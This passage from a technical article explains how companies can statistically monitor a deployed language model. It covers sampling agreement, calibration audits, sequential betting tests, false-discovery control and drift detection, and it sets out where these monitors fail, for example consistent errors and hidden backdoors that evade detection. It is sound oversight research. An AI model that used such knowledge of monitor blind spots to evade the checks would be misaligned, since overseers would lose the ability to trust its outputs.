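| 20 | 1.6 points (500 prompts) | 3.2 points (121 prompts) |

If there is no reference answer, drawing one is also a fixed cost. If the overseer uses a single answer as the reference, c equals s and the formula gives one further sample, so the overseer should draw two answers per prompt. If the overseer draws ten answers to choose the reference, the formula gives three further samples.

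The supply of prompts may also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a budget between questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding new questions took priority. Once all 200 available questions had been used, a plan that could only add questions stopped improving, and trying different wordings worked better.

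If the company cares only about a fixed set of contracts, sampling the whole set eliminates the error from choosing some questions and not others, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows. The remaining error comes from variation between repeated answers, and more repeats will reduce it.

### When one prompt is enough

The company that wants to know the notice period in one contract doesn't need the population claim, because its decision depends on that contract. The model's behaviour on other contracts would matter only as a prior. The same is true of a runtime monitor checking each live query, provided that its samples don't share their reasoning.

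The company does need the population claim if it is choosing a model to read all its contracts, or if it wants to stop sampling and rely on past results. On the AIME problems, a monitor could reasonably treat the model's answers to the 36 certified problems as settled and send the other 114 problems to a person. Those 36 certificates would not justify skipping the test on the next problem.

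## Testing whether confidence matches accuracy

Even genuine, independent samples can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as overlooking the contract's amendment. To find out how often the model's consistent answers are right, the company needs questions it already knows the answers to.

### Errors that repeat

Whether more samples help depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this with two quantities: the probability p that an answer is right, and the share κ of wrong answers that are the same as the most common wrong one. The correct answer then leads its strongest rival by

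p − κ(1 − p)

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers are identical, the correct answer leads that wrong answer by 10 points, and a large enough vote will usually find it. If 90% are identical, the correct answer trails by 14 points, and a larger vote picks the wrong answer more reliably. Drawing more samples changes neither the model's accuracy, p, nor the share of its wrong answers that are identical, κ.

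On hard questions, a wrong answer fairly often gets more votes than the correct one. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, drew nine answers to each MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and this happened on 28% and 27% of problems respectively. In most of these cases, no wrong answer had six votes, so an overseer would have had some warning. But a wrong answer had at least six of the nine votes on 6% of problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 12% for Qwen.

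In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which 15 samples and the model's answer at temperature 0 all contain the same mistake. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors. Semantic entropy separated the varying errors from correct answers well, with detection scores of 82% to 92%. For repeated errors, the scores were 36% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores can fall below 50% because repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have some entropy from a few samples that differ.

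Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. This chance rose in all ten such comparisons. Across the ten, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. An overseer of a reasoning model will therefore get less warning of each error from disagreement among samples.

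Small details of a question can trigger these errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a school mathematics problem on which gpt-oss-20b repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed preference for certain wrong answers could explain why a model's wrong answers agree across runs. They estimated the preference on each question from some of the model's runs and used it to simulate independent answers. For five open models, the simulated wrong answers agreed about as much as the real ones. For GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, the simulation reproduced only 59% to 78% of the agreement, but the GPT-4.1 data were collected differently, which may explain the gap.

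Asking the model to check its own work doesn't solve the problem either. When Qwen3-8B's answer changed partway through its reasoning, Shen and Yao showed it both answers without saying which came first. It chose the later one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on one set of questions and 7% of the time on another.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

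Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and set of questions, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. The table covers GPQA Diamond, whose science questions have four options each.

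| Model | Share of answers that were wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |

The most consistent model in each family was not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 58% of them, compared with 63% for Sonnet. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. Some questions may also have had wrong answer keys, which would make the models look less accurate than they were.

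The same level of agreement means something different on easier questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer five times out of five on 75 of 77 questions from the US law school admission test. It was wrong on only two, and repeated the same wrong answer each time. Its unanimous answers on this test were therefore right about 97% of the time. All these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6, and an overseer shouldn't assume the figures carry over to a new model or type of question.

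Agreement can still rank answers well, even if it is a poor guide to how often they are right. For the two Qwen3 models in Althoubi's experiments, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the questions and on whether reasoning was switched on. For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA Diamond, the figure was only about 60%. The accuracy that goes with a given score also differs between models. When Althoubi fitted a confidence score to Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, its average gap from actual accuracy was 34 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a score fitted to the Olmo models themselves.

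A second model can expose some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error on a question, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made that same error only 9.6% of the time. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. These results don't contradict each other, because Tan and colleagues used questions with open answers and Ding used multiple choice, which offers few wrong options. Neither study gives an overseer a way to turn agreement between models into a probability of being right, so someone still has to label answers to estimate that probability.

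### Measuring calibration in bands

To check calibration, an auditor compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. The confidence can be an agreement rate, a figure the model outputs or any other score between 0 and 1. Few answers have exactly the same score, so auditors usually group answers into bands, such as 85% to 95%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right.

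The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose 150 answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and another 50 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10, or 6.25 percentage points.

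*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of the four, so the most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated.

Small differences in expected calibration error (ECE) mean little, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and measured accuracy. With 600 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 4 percentage points. ECE can also hide a serious problem in a band with few answers. An overseer who will trust only answers above 90% confidence should check the accuracy of those answers separately.

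### How many labels one band needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether answers given 90% confidence are really right only 80% of the time. The formula for a fixed test of two agreement rates also applies here, with correct answers in place of matches. With a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a calibrated model, and an 80% chance of noticing the problem if it exists, the company needs

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² = 68.9

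or 69 labelled questions. The approximation is again slightly low. The smallest test that meets both targets exactly uses 78 labels and concludes that the model is overconfident if at least 13 answers are wrong. If each label costs $5, the price of a review in the earlier example, this comes to $390.

Estimating the accuracy takes more labels than detecting a 10-point shortfall. For a margin of five points either way with 95% confidence, the company needs

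n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

if the accuracy is about 90%. If it is really 80%, the company needs about 246, because results vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%.

These are numbers of different questions, and repeating a question doesn't reduce how many are needed. The labels must also be reliable. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear right about 86% of the time, almost halfway to the 80% that the company is trying to detect.

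The total number of labels grows slightly faster than the number of bands. Each band needs its own labels, and it needs more of them as bands are added, because the auditor has to lower the error level in each band to keep the overall chance of a false accusation at 5%. The table uses the approximate formula to show the total if every band needed as many labels as the 90% band.

| Bands tested | Error level per band | Labels per band | Total labels | Cost at $5 each |
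|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69 | 69 | $345 |
| 5 | 1% | 108 | 540 | $2,700 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 124 | 1,240 | $6,200 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 139 | 2,780 | $13,900 |

The real totals would be higher, because bands near the middle need more labels. Telling 50% accuracy from 40% takes 153 labels at the 5% error level, compared with 69 for telling 90% from 80%. Estimating accuracy to within five points in each of ten bands, centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, would take about 2,570 labels in total.

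Some bands may also contain few answers. If only 5% of questions fall into the 90% band, the company must put about 1,380 questions to the model to find 69 of them. It can calculate the confidence first and label only the answers in that band, for $345, but finding them would cost about $2,200 at 20 samples per question and 8 cents per sample. An overseer who uses a single cut-off can save most of this effort by testing only the answers above it.

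### Betting that the model is overconfident

An auditor who gets labels one at a time will want to stop as soon as the problem is clear. The imaginary betting used to certify a majority also works here. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, built betting tests for forecasts that give a probability for every possible value of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, provide a version for outcomes with only two possibilities, such as right and wrong.

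Let p be the confidence in an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The company starts with $1, and each label multiplies its money by

1 + λ(Y − p)

where λ is the stake. If the model is calibrated, Y − p is zero on average, so no stake makes money in the long run. A negative λ makes money if the model is right less often than its confidence implies. By Ville's inequality, a model that is right at least 90% of the time when it has 90% confidence gives the company at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

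If the company suspects that the true accuracy is 80%, the money grows fastest with a stake of

λ = (0.8 − 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.1) = −1.11

Each right answer then multiplies the money by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and each wrong answer by 0.2/0.1, or 2. These are the same ratios as in Wald's test. At 80% accuracy, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of

0.8 × ln 0.89 + 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.044

per label. Reaching $20 requires a total growth of ln 20, or 3.00, so the test takes about 3.00/0.044 ≈ 67 labels on average. The true figure is a few labels higher because the money usually overshoots $20.

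This is close to the 69 labels of the fixed test, but the length of a run varies a lot. Half the runs finish within about 53 labels, but an 80% chance of detecting the problem requires about 105, compared with 78 for the exact fixed test. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge this loss of power. In return, the auditor can stop at any time. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations of forecasters who decided when to stop based on the data, common tests with a nominal error level of 5% gave false findings up to 15% of the time.

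The stake also affects how quickly the test notices a different problem from the one the company had in mind.

| True accuracy at 90% confidence | Average labels with the stake chosen for 80% | Average labels with the best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 20 |
| 80% | 67 | 67 |
| 85% | 780 | 245 |

A mixture of stakes protects against a bad guess, as it did in the company's test for a majority. But even with the best stake, detecting a gap of five points takes 245 labels.

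The bet can use a different p for every answer, so the company could run a single test on all its answers without dividing them into bands. But if the model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the gains and losses could cancel out. To prevent this, the company can divide its $1 equally among ten bands, bet separately in each and stop when the total reaches $20. If only the 90% band is overconfident, its 10 cents must grow 200-fold, which takes about 119 labels in that band.

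Errors can also cancel out over time. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, explain that forecasts that are too low in one period and too high in the next can look well calibrated in a single test at the end. Their sequential tests found calibration failures during the global financial crisis and the post-pandemic inflation that full-period tests often missed. An overseer could face the same problem if a provider updates a model during an audit.

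### Showing that calibration is good enough

If the company's money never reaches $20, the model may still be miscalibrated, because the company may have too few labels to detect it. With 20 labels, a fixed test at the 5% level detects overconfidence only if at least five answers are wrong, and a model with 80% accuracy would escape detection 63% of the time. An overseer who treated the lack of a finding as evidence of calibration would be more likely to trust a model after a smaller audit.

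The test also limits the wrong error for this purpose. Its 5% significance level is the chance of flagging a calibrated model as miscalibrated. To limit the chance of trusting a poorly calibrated model, the company has to start from the hypothesis that calibration is inadequate and try to reject it.

No number of labels can prove that accuracy is exactly 90%, so the company needs to decide how large a gap it can tolerate. Suppose it will accept an accuracy above 85% for answers given 90% confidence. It now bets against the claim that accuracy is 85% or less. Each right answer multiplies its money by 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, and each wrong one by 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average growth is

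0.9 × ln 1.06 + 0.1 × ln 0.67 = 0.0109

using unrounded ratios, so the company needs about 275 labels to reach $20. If it could accept any accuracy above 80%, it would need only about 82.

A company that also wants to rule out underconfidence can make a second bet, against the claim that accuracy is 95% or more. This takes about 145 labels on average if the true accuracy is 90%. The company can declare calibration adequate if both bets reach $20. It doesn't need to split the 5% error level between them. If calibration is inadequate, accuracy is either too low or too high, and the bet against whichever claim is true has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20.

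### Getting more from each label

An auditor can use fewer labels by predicting the results of unchecked questions. *CELEUS*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, combines such predictions with a rule that favours the most informative questions. Its intervals for a model's average score stay valid however often the auditor checks them. In their experiments, the method reached its target precision after evaluating 54% to 62% fewer questions than the comparison methods.

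Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a similar approach, with predictions learned from the results of earlier models. If there are N questions and the auditor picks question i with probability qᵢ, the result gives an estimate of the new model's accuracy:

average prediction + (Yᵢ − predictionᵢ) / (N × qᵢ)

Suppose the predictions average 85%, and the auditor picks a question at random, with every question equally likely. If the prediction for that question is 70%, the estimate is 115% when the model gets it right and 15% when it gets it wrong. Each estimate is very noisy, but over many questions the average of these estimates approaches the true accuracy, even if the predictions are bad. Good predictions reduce the noise, so the auditor needs fewer labels. If the auditor makes a question twice as likely to be picked, the formula halves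 that question's correction to the average prediction to compensate.

Choosing questions cleverly can backfire. A question with only a tenth of the usual chance of being picked gets a correction ten times as large, and the auditor has to make smaller bets to avoid losing everything on one result. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model on 500 questions, aiming for intervals 5 to 15 percentage points wide. No rule for choosing questions was best in every case, and picking them at random was often competitive. They warn that their program checks only a grid of possible accuracies and doesn't in general guarantee the stated error level.

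If the saving reported for CELEUS applied to the 138 labels needed to estimate accuracy in one band, about 60 labels would be enough. That is probably optimistic for checking high-confidence answers, because the predictions would have to identify which of the model's consistent answers are wrong, and the model's agreement rate helps little with that. Results from other models may help more.

Auditors can also waste labels by using the same ones to choose a method and to judge it. Suppose the company tries 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and number of samples on the same labelled questions, and reports the error rate of the best one. That combination probably did well partly by luck, so its reported error rate is probably too low. When Li and Long repeated this kind of selection on random subsets of school mathematics questions, ordinary 95% upper limits were too low in up to 22.5%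 of cases, when they should be too low in at most 5%.

Their remedy is a *PAC-Bayes certificate*, an upper limit on the error rate that holds for every combination at once and at every stage of the audit. With M combinations, n labelled questions and an error level of δ, it guarantees that

kl(observed error rate, true error rate) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n × n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a measure of how far apart two rates are. The auditor must list the combinations before seeing the labels, but can then check the results as often as they like and pick any combination.

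On 659 school mathematics questions, the best of four combinations for GPT-4.1 mini had an observed error rate of 3.9%. The right-hand side is 21.3/659, or 0.032, which gives an upper limit of 10.9%. The error rate on another 660 questions was also 3.9%, so the limit was valid but loose. Choosing among four combinations contributed only 1.4 of the 21.3, and most of the rest comes from allowing the auditor to stop at any time. To bring the limit within twice the true error rate, the auditor would need about 570 labels for an error rate of 10% and 4,080 for one of 2%. Li and Long acknowledge that, in their larger audits, the limits were tighter when each combination had its own anytime-valid interval and a share of the error level.

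The certificate covers any loss between 0 and 1. An overseer could therefore assign a loss of 1 whenever a rule leads it to trust a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The certificate would then give an upper bound on how often the rule leads to that mistake, even if the overseer chose the rule's confidence cut-off using the same labels.

### When the confidence score is itself an estimate

So far, each answer's confidence has been a known number. If the confidence is an agreement rate, the overseer has to estimate it from a few samples, and errors in the estimate make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

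Suppose the true agreement rate is 95% for half of the company's questions and 70% for the other half, and the reference answers in each half are right at the same rate. Agreement is then perfectly calibrated. But the company doesn't know the true rates, so it draws ten samples per question and uses the share that match the reference answer as its confidence score.

| Matches out of ten | Apparent confidence | Actual accuracy |
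|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 94% |
| 9 | 90% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 76% |
| 7 | 70% | 71% |
| 6 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |

The model appears overconfident at the top of the table and underconfident at the bottom. Questions with ten matches include some 70% questions that matched more often than expected by chance, and a confidence of 100% is too high even for the 95% questions among them. Almost all questions with five matches are 70% questions that happened to match less often than expected. More labels would measure these gaps more precisely but wouldn't remove them. More samples per question would reduce them, although Ding notes that even 50 samples leave substantial noise.

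For most purposes, the company doesn't need the true agreement rate. It can treat "nine matches out of ten" as a score and use labels to find out how often answers with that score are correct. In this example, it would find that 88% are correct and could use that figure as its confidence in such answers from then on.

The corrected figure applies only if the company keeps sampling the same way. With five samples per question instead of ten, unanimous answers would be right 91% of the time rather than 94%. A stopping rule also changes what the score means, because a rule that stops once the answers agree tends to stop when the observed agreement is unusually high. An auditor should therefore label answers produced with the same sampling procedure the monitor will use, including its stopping rule and cap on samples.

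## Running the test on live queries

An auditor's labels apply only to the way the monitor samples, so the company has to settle the monitor's whole procedure before it pays for labels. Suppose its staff use an internal tool to ask the model about contracts. They will wait up to a minute for an answer, and the company will pay for at most eleven samples per question.

### The monitor's loop

The monitor uses the imaginary bet from the majority test and stakes 90% of its money each time, so a match multiplies the money by 1.9 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. For each question, the monitor follows these steps:

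1. Draw one answer, hold it back from the user, and start with $1.
2. Draw another answer in a separate request, check whether it means the same as the held answer, and update the money.
3. If the money has reached $20, release the held answer.
4. If two answers have failed to match, escalate the question to a person, or withhold the answer if nobody is free.
5. If the minute is up, escalate or withhold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

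As before, the monitor releases an answer after five straight matches, or after nine matches in ten comparisons if one of the first five is a mismatch. After two mismatches the money can't reach $20 within ten comparisons, so step 4 only makes the refusal come sooner than it would at the cap. The monitor releases 93% of answers with an agreement rate of 95%, 46% of those at 80% and 3.6% of those at 50%.

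If time runs out without a verdict, the monitor has to treat the question as a failure. Releasing the answer would let slow questions, which may well be the hard ones, skip the test. If the monitor counted only the samples that arrived in time, quick answers would be overrepresented, and those may match each other more often than slow ones do. The monitor should instead count samples in the order it requested them and treat a missing one as a mismatch.

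### One at a time or in batches

If each answer takes ten seconds, a monitor that samples one at a time can draw only six in a minute. It would have to refuse any question with even one mismatch, and its release rate at 95% agreement would fall from 93% to 77%.

The monitor can solve this by requesting answers in batches. A first batch of six gives it the held answer and five comparisons. It releases the answer if all five match, refuses if two or more don't, and requests five more if exactly one doesn't. With enough time, sampling one by one would lead to the same decisions.

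| Way of sampling | Average samples at 95% agreement | Average samples at 50% agreement | Average wait at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no time limit | 6.9 | 4.9 | 69 seconds |
| Six, then five more if needed | 7.0 | 6.8 | 12 seconds |
| All eleven at once | 11 | 11 | 10 seconds |

The two-batch plan uses almost no extra samples on consistent questions, because the monitor needs at least six samples to release anything. It wastes about two samples on questions at 50% agreement, where the monitor would often refuse sooner if it sampled one by one. A batch takes as long as its slowest answer, so the real waits would be somewhat longer.

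### Stopping when the vote can't change

A simpler monitor draws a fixed number of answers, such as 16, and releases the most common one. The winner is often certain before the last sample. Suppose "30 days" has nine votes after eleven samples and "60 days" has two. Even if the remaining five samples are all "60 days", "30 days" will win by nine votes to seven.

*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) turns this into a certificate. The monitor stops sampling when the leading answer is ahead of every rival by more votes than there are samples left, or by exactly that many if it would win a tie. If new answers could still appear, the leading answer must also have more votes than there are samples left, which delays the stop by at most one sample. The certificate doesn't assume the samples are independent, because it holds however the remaining samples turn out.

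The margin determines how much this saves. If the leading answer has a margin of m, its lead after n samples is about mn votes. With a cap of B, the vote is certain when mn reaches B − n, so the monitor stops after about B/(1 + m) samples and saves a share of

m / (1 + m)

The saving is 39% for the notice-period question, which has a margin of 65 points, and 17% for the cost of ending the contract, which has a margin of 20 points. It can't exceed half, because until half the samples are drawn, the rest could outvote the leading answer even if every sample so far agreed on it. The formula applies to large caps, and with a cap of 16 samples the saving is usually a little smaller.

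Other rules stop sooner by accepting some risk of changing the result. Adaptive-Consistency stops when the leading answer is probably ahead of the runner-up. *Early-stopping windows* divide the samples into small groups, for example of four, and stop when all the answers in one group match. A third approach uses the votes so far to estimate the answer distribution, calculates the chance that the remaining samples would change the winner, and stops when that chance is small. A *majority lock* is as safe as the certificate but slower, because it stops only when one answer has more than half of all the votes the cap allows.

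Li and Li compared these rules on 2,000 recorded runs of 16 answers each, from five small open models on multiple-choice questions.

| Rule | Calls saved | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 28.4% | None, guaranteed |
| Majority lock | 22.3% | None, guaranteed |
| Adaptive-Consistency, 99% confidence | 25.4% | None observed |
| Adaptive-Consistency, 95% confidence | 40.8% | 0.30% |
| Windows of eight | 15.3% | None observed |
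| Windows of four | 37.2% | 0.45% |
| Estimated chance of a change at most 0.5% | 55.8% | 2.1% |
| Estimated chance of a change at most 20% | 83.4% | 17.6% |

The 2,000 runs produced no changed outputs, but they cover only 200 different questions, and Li and Li calculate that the true share of changed outputs could be as high as 1.8%. The estimated chances are also too optimistic. A limit of 0.5% led to changes in 2.1% of runs, because a few early votes make the leader look safer than it is.

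Looser rules save much more when the model is very consistent. Li and Li also had Qwen3-14B reason through 100 competition mathematics problems, with a cap of 32 answers. The certificate saved 42% of the tokens, while Adaptive-Consistency at 95% saved 78% without changing any of the 200 votes. The certificate saved a slightly larger share of calls (45%) than of tokens, mainly because problems with long answers took more samples to settle.

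Making fewer calls doesn't always shorten the wait. On 48 multiple-choice questions, sampling in batches of four took 113 seconds per question for all 16 answers, 89 seconds with the certificate and 58 seconds with Adaptive-Consistency. Requesting all 16 at once took 40 seconds. A monitor with a tight deadline might therefore do best to request every sample at once. *MARS* (2026) describes a way to use fewer tokens by stopping parallel answers before they finish, while limiting the risk of changing the vote. It saved 41% of tokens on one set of competition problems and 31% on another.

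The certificate guarantees only that stopping early gives the same winner as the full vote, not that the winner is the model's most likely answer. If a model splits 60:40 between two answers, the less likely one wins a vote of 15 about 21% of the time, and stopping early under the certificate gives the same result. The winner can also have little support, such as six votes against five for each of two rivals. A monitor that has to judge whether the model's answers are stable therefore still needs a test of agreement.

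### Errors add up over many queries

A 5% error level applies to each question separately. If the monitor handles 10,000 questions that it should refuse, a 5% level permits up to 500 false trusts on average, and a 1% level permits up to 100.

The error level also does not limit the share of released answers that are false trusts, because that share depends partly on how many questions deserve release. The table shows the results of applying the company's monitor to 10,000 questions, some with 95% agreement and the rest with 50%.

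| Questions at 95% agreement | Questions at 50% agreement | Correct releases | False trusts | Share of releases that are false trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 7,450 | 72 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 931 | 325 | 26% |

The company could try to avoid even one false trust by dividing its 5% error level among the 10,000 questions. The money would then have to reach $200,000 before each release, which takes 20 straight matches instead of five. For most purposes, it would be enough to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of releases that are false trusts.

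Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, provide a method for questions that arrive one at a time. The company first gives each question a weight, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For question t, with weight wₜ, the error level is

αₜ = α × wₜ × (releases so far + 1)

and the monitor releases the answer if its money reaches 1/αₜ. Each release makes the next one easier, because one false trust matters less among many releases.

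To see why this works, suppose the monitor falsely trusts question t after R earlier releases. The final number of releases is then at least R + 1, so this error adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. The chance of the error is at most αₜ times the average money, and the average money is at most $1 when the model doesn't deserve trust. The factors of R + 1 cancel, so question t adds at most α × wₜ to the expected share, and all the questions together add at most α. The argument holds even if answers to different questions depend on each other, as they might after a model update.

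If the company plans for 10,000 questions with equal weights and a 5% limit, the number of samples per release changes greatly over the stream.

| Releases so far | Money needed | Straight matches needed | Average comparisons at 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | $1,980 | 12 | 16 |
| 1,000 | $200 | 9 | 11 |
| 8,000 | $25 | 6 | 8 |

This causes a problem for a monitor with a cap. Ten straight matches turn $1 into only $613, so the company's monitor could never make its first release, and the requirement would never fall. The company could allow more samples at the start, or it could divide the stream into blocks of 30 questions, each with its own 5% limit. With blocks, the first release in each takes ten straight matches, and after ten releases the next one takes seven. But the limit then applies to each block, not to the whole stream.

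The method's guarantee is also stronger than Xu and Ramdas first showed. In *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) explain that it limits the expected value of the highest false share reached at any time, so the company can stop and review its releases after a bad week without losing the guarantee. They also give improved versions that never release fewer answers than the original. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies how to use feedback that arrives after each decision, such as a lawyer's correction, and lists filtering a language model's outputs as one application.

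### Detecting a fall in agreement

The company's limits and labels describe the model as it was during the audit. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed models need continuous monitoring for this reason. In Xie's framework, the monitor turns each interaction into a score, combines the scores so far into one statistic, and raises an alarm when that statistic crosses a threshold. The score could measure agreement, calibration, refusals or how often people correct the model.

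The company already gets at least two answers to every question, so it can use whether the first two match as its score. It can ignore later comparisons, because their number depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the first two answers normally match on 90% of questions, and the company wants to know if this falls to 80%.

The *cumulative sum* procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, suits this task. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

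- a mismatch adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693;
- a match subtracts ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118;
- if the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Apart from the reset, these are the steps of Wald's test with the signs reversed. Without the reset, months of good performance would build up a large negative score, and a fall in agreement would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

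A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the usual measure is the average number of questions before one occurs. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that this average is at least eʰ. To average at least 10,000 questions before a false alarm, the company can set h to ln 10,000, or about 9.21.

When agreement falls to 80%, the score rises by an average of

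0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044

per question. Dividing 9.21 by 0.044 gives a delay of about 207 questions, and a more exact calculation gives about 190. No procedure with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), provided that the two rates are correct and the observations are independent.

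With h at 9.21, the average wait for a false alarm would be more than 300,000 questions, far longer than the bound guarantees. A threshold of about 5.6 would bring that wait close to 10,000 questions and cut the detection delay to about 110. The company should check any such threshold on its own records, since related questions from one user could produce several mismatches together.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If agreement falls only to 85%, the score barely rises on average, and detecting the change with the original threshold takes roughly 800 questions.

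The company can use the same procedure for accuracy, with right and wrong answers in place of matches and mismatches. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the delay is again about 190 observations, but each one needs a label. If a lawyer checks 2% of the answers at $5 per label, the delay is about 9,500 questions and the labels cost about $950.

Calibration can also worsen gradually. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tested a betting method designed to detect this. When drift spread slowly through the data, the method detected it in 96% of runs, but only after an average of 1,919 observations.

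### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Agreement on live questions can fall because the model has changed or because staff have started asking harder questions. To tell which, the company can compare the current model with the audited version on the same prompts.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a betting test for this. The overseer sends each new prompt to both versions and scores both outputs between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number, and the overseer's money is multiplied by

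[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / e^ε

The overseer trains φ on earlier prompts to make the money grow as fast as possible if the versions differ. If the versions behave alike, the difference averages zero and no choice of φ makes money on average, so the usual 5% limit on false alarms applies.

The tolerance ε allows for differences that don't matter. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only a model's sampling settings. Over 1,000 prompts, this tolerance divides the money by about 45, so the bets have to win steadily to make up for the loss.

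They tested the method by removing the safety training from three open models in small steps. With up to 2,000 samples and no tolerance, the test detected even the smallest changes to Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When the model had not changed, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. In a separate comparison of translation quality, it distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translator within 100 samples in nearly every run.

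Richter and colleagues warn that the test can miss changes confined to rare prompts, such as a hidden backdoor. The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour. Agreement is easy to score, since the company can draw two answers from each version and count a match as 1. But the company must collect the old version's answers before the provider withdraws that version.

### Monitoring in practice

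*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends a service 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, compares the answers with earlier ones, and uses e-values to accumulate evidence of a change. It needs only the model's outputs.

In controlled tests with hourly checks, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different server software and reduced numerical precision at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, so a company worried about small changes in settings would have to wait most of a day.

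Leshin and colleagues also monitored several companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2, in late 2025. In November, they detected no changes in the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's service raised an alarm. In December, the system flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. If a service changes at nearly every check, the overseer learns little from an alarm, and switching providers may be the better remedy.

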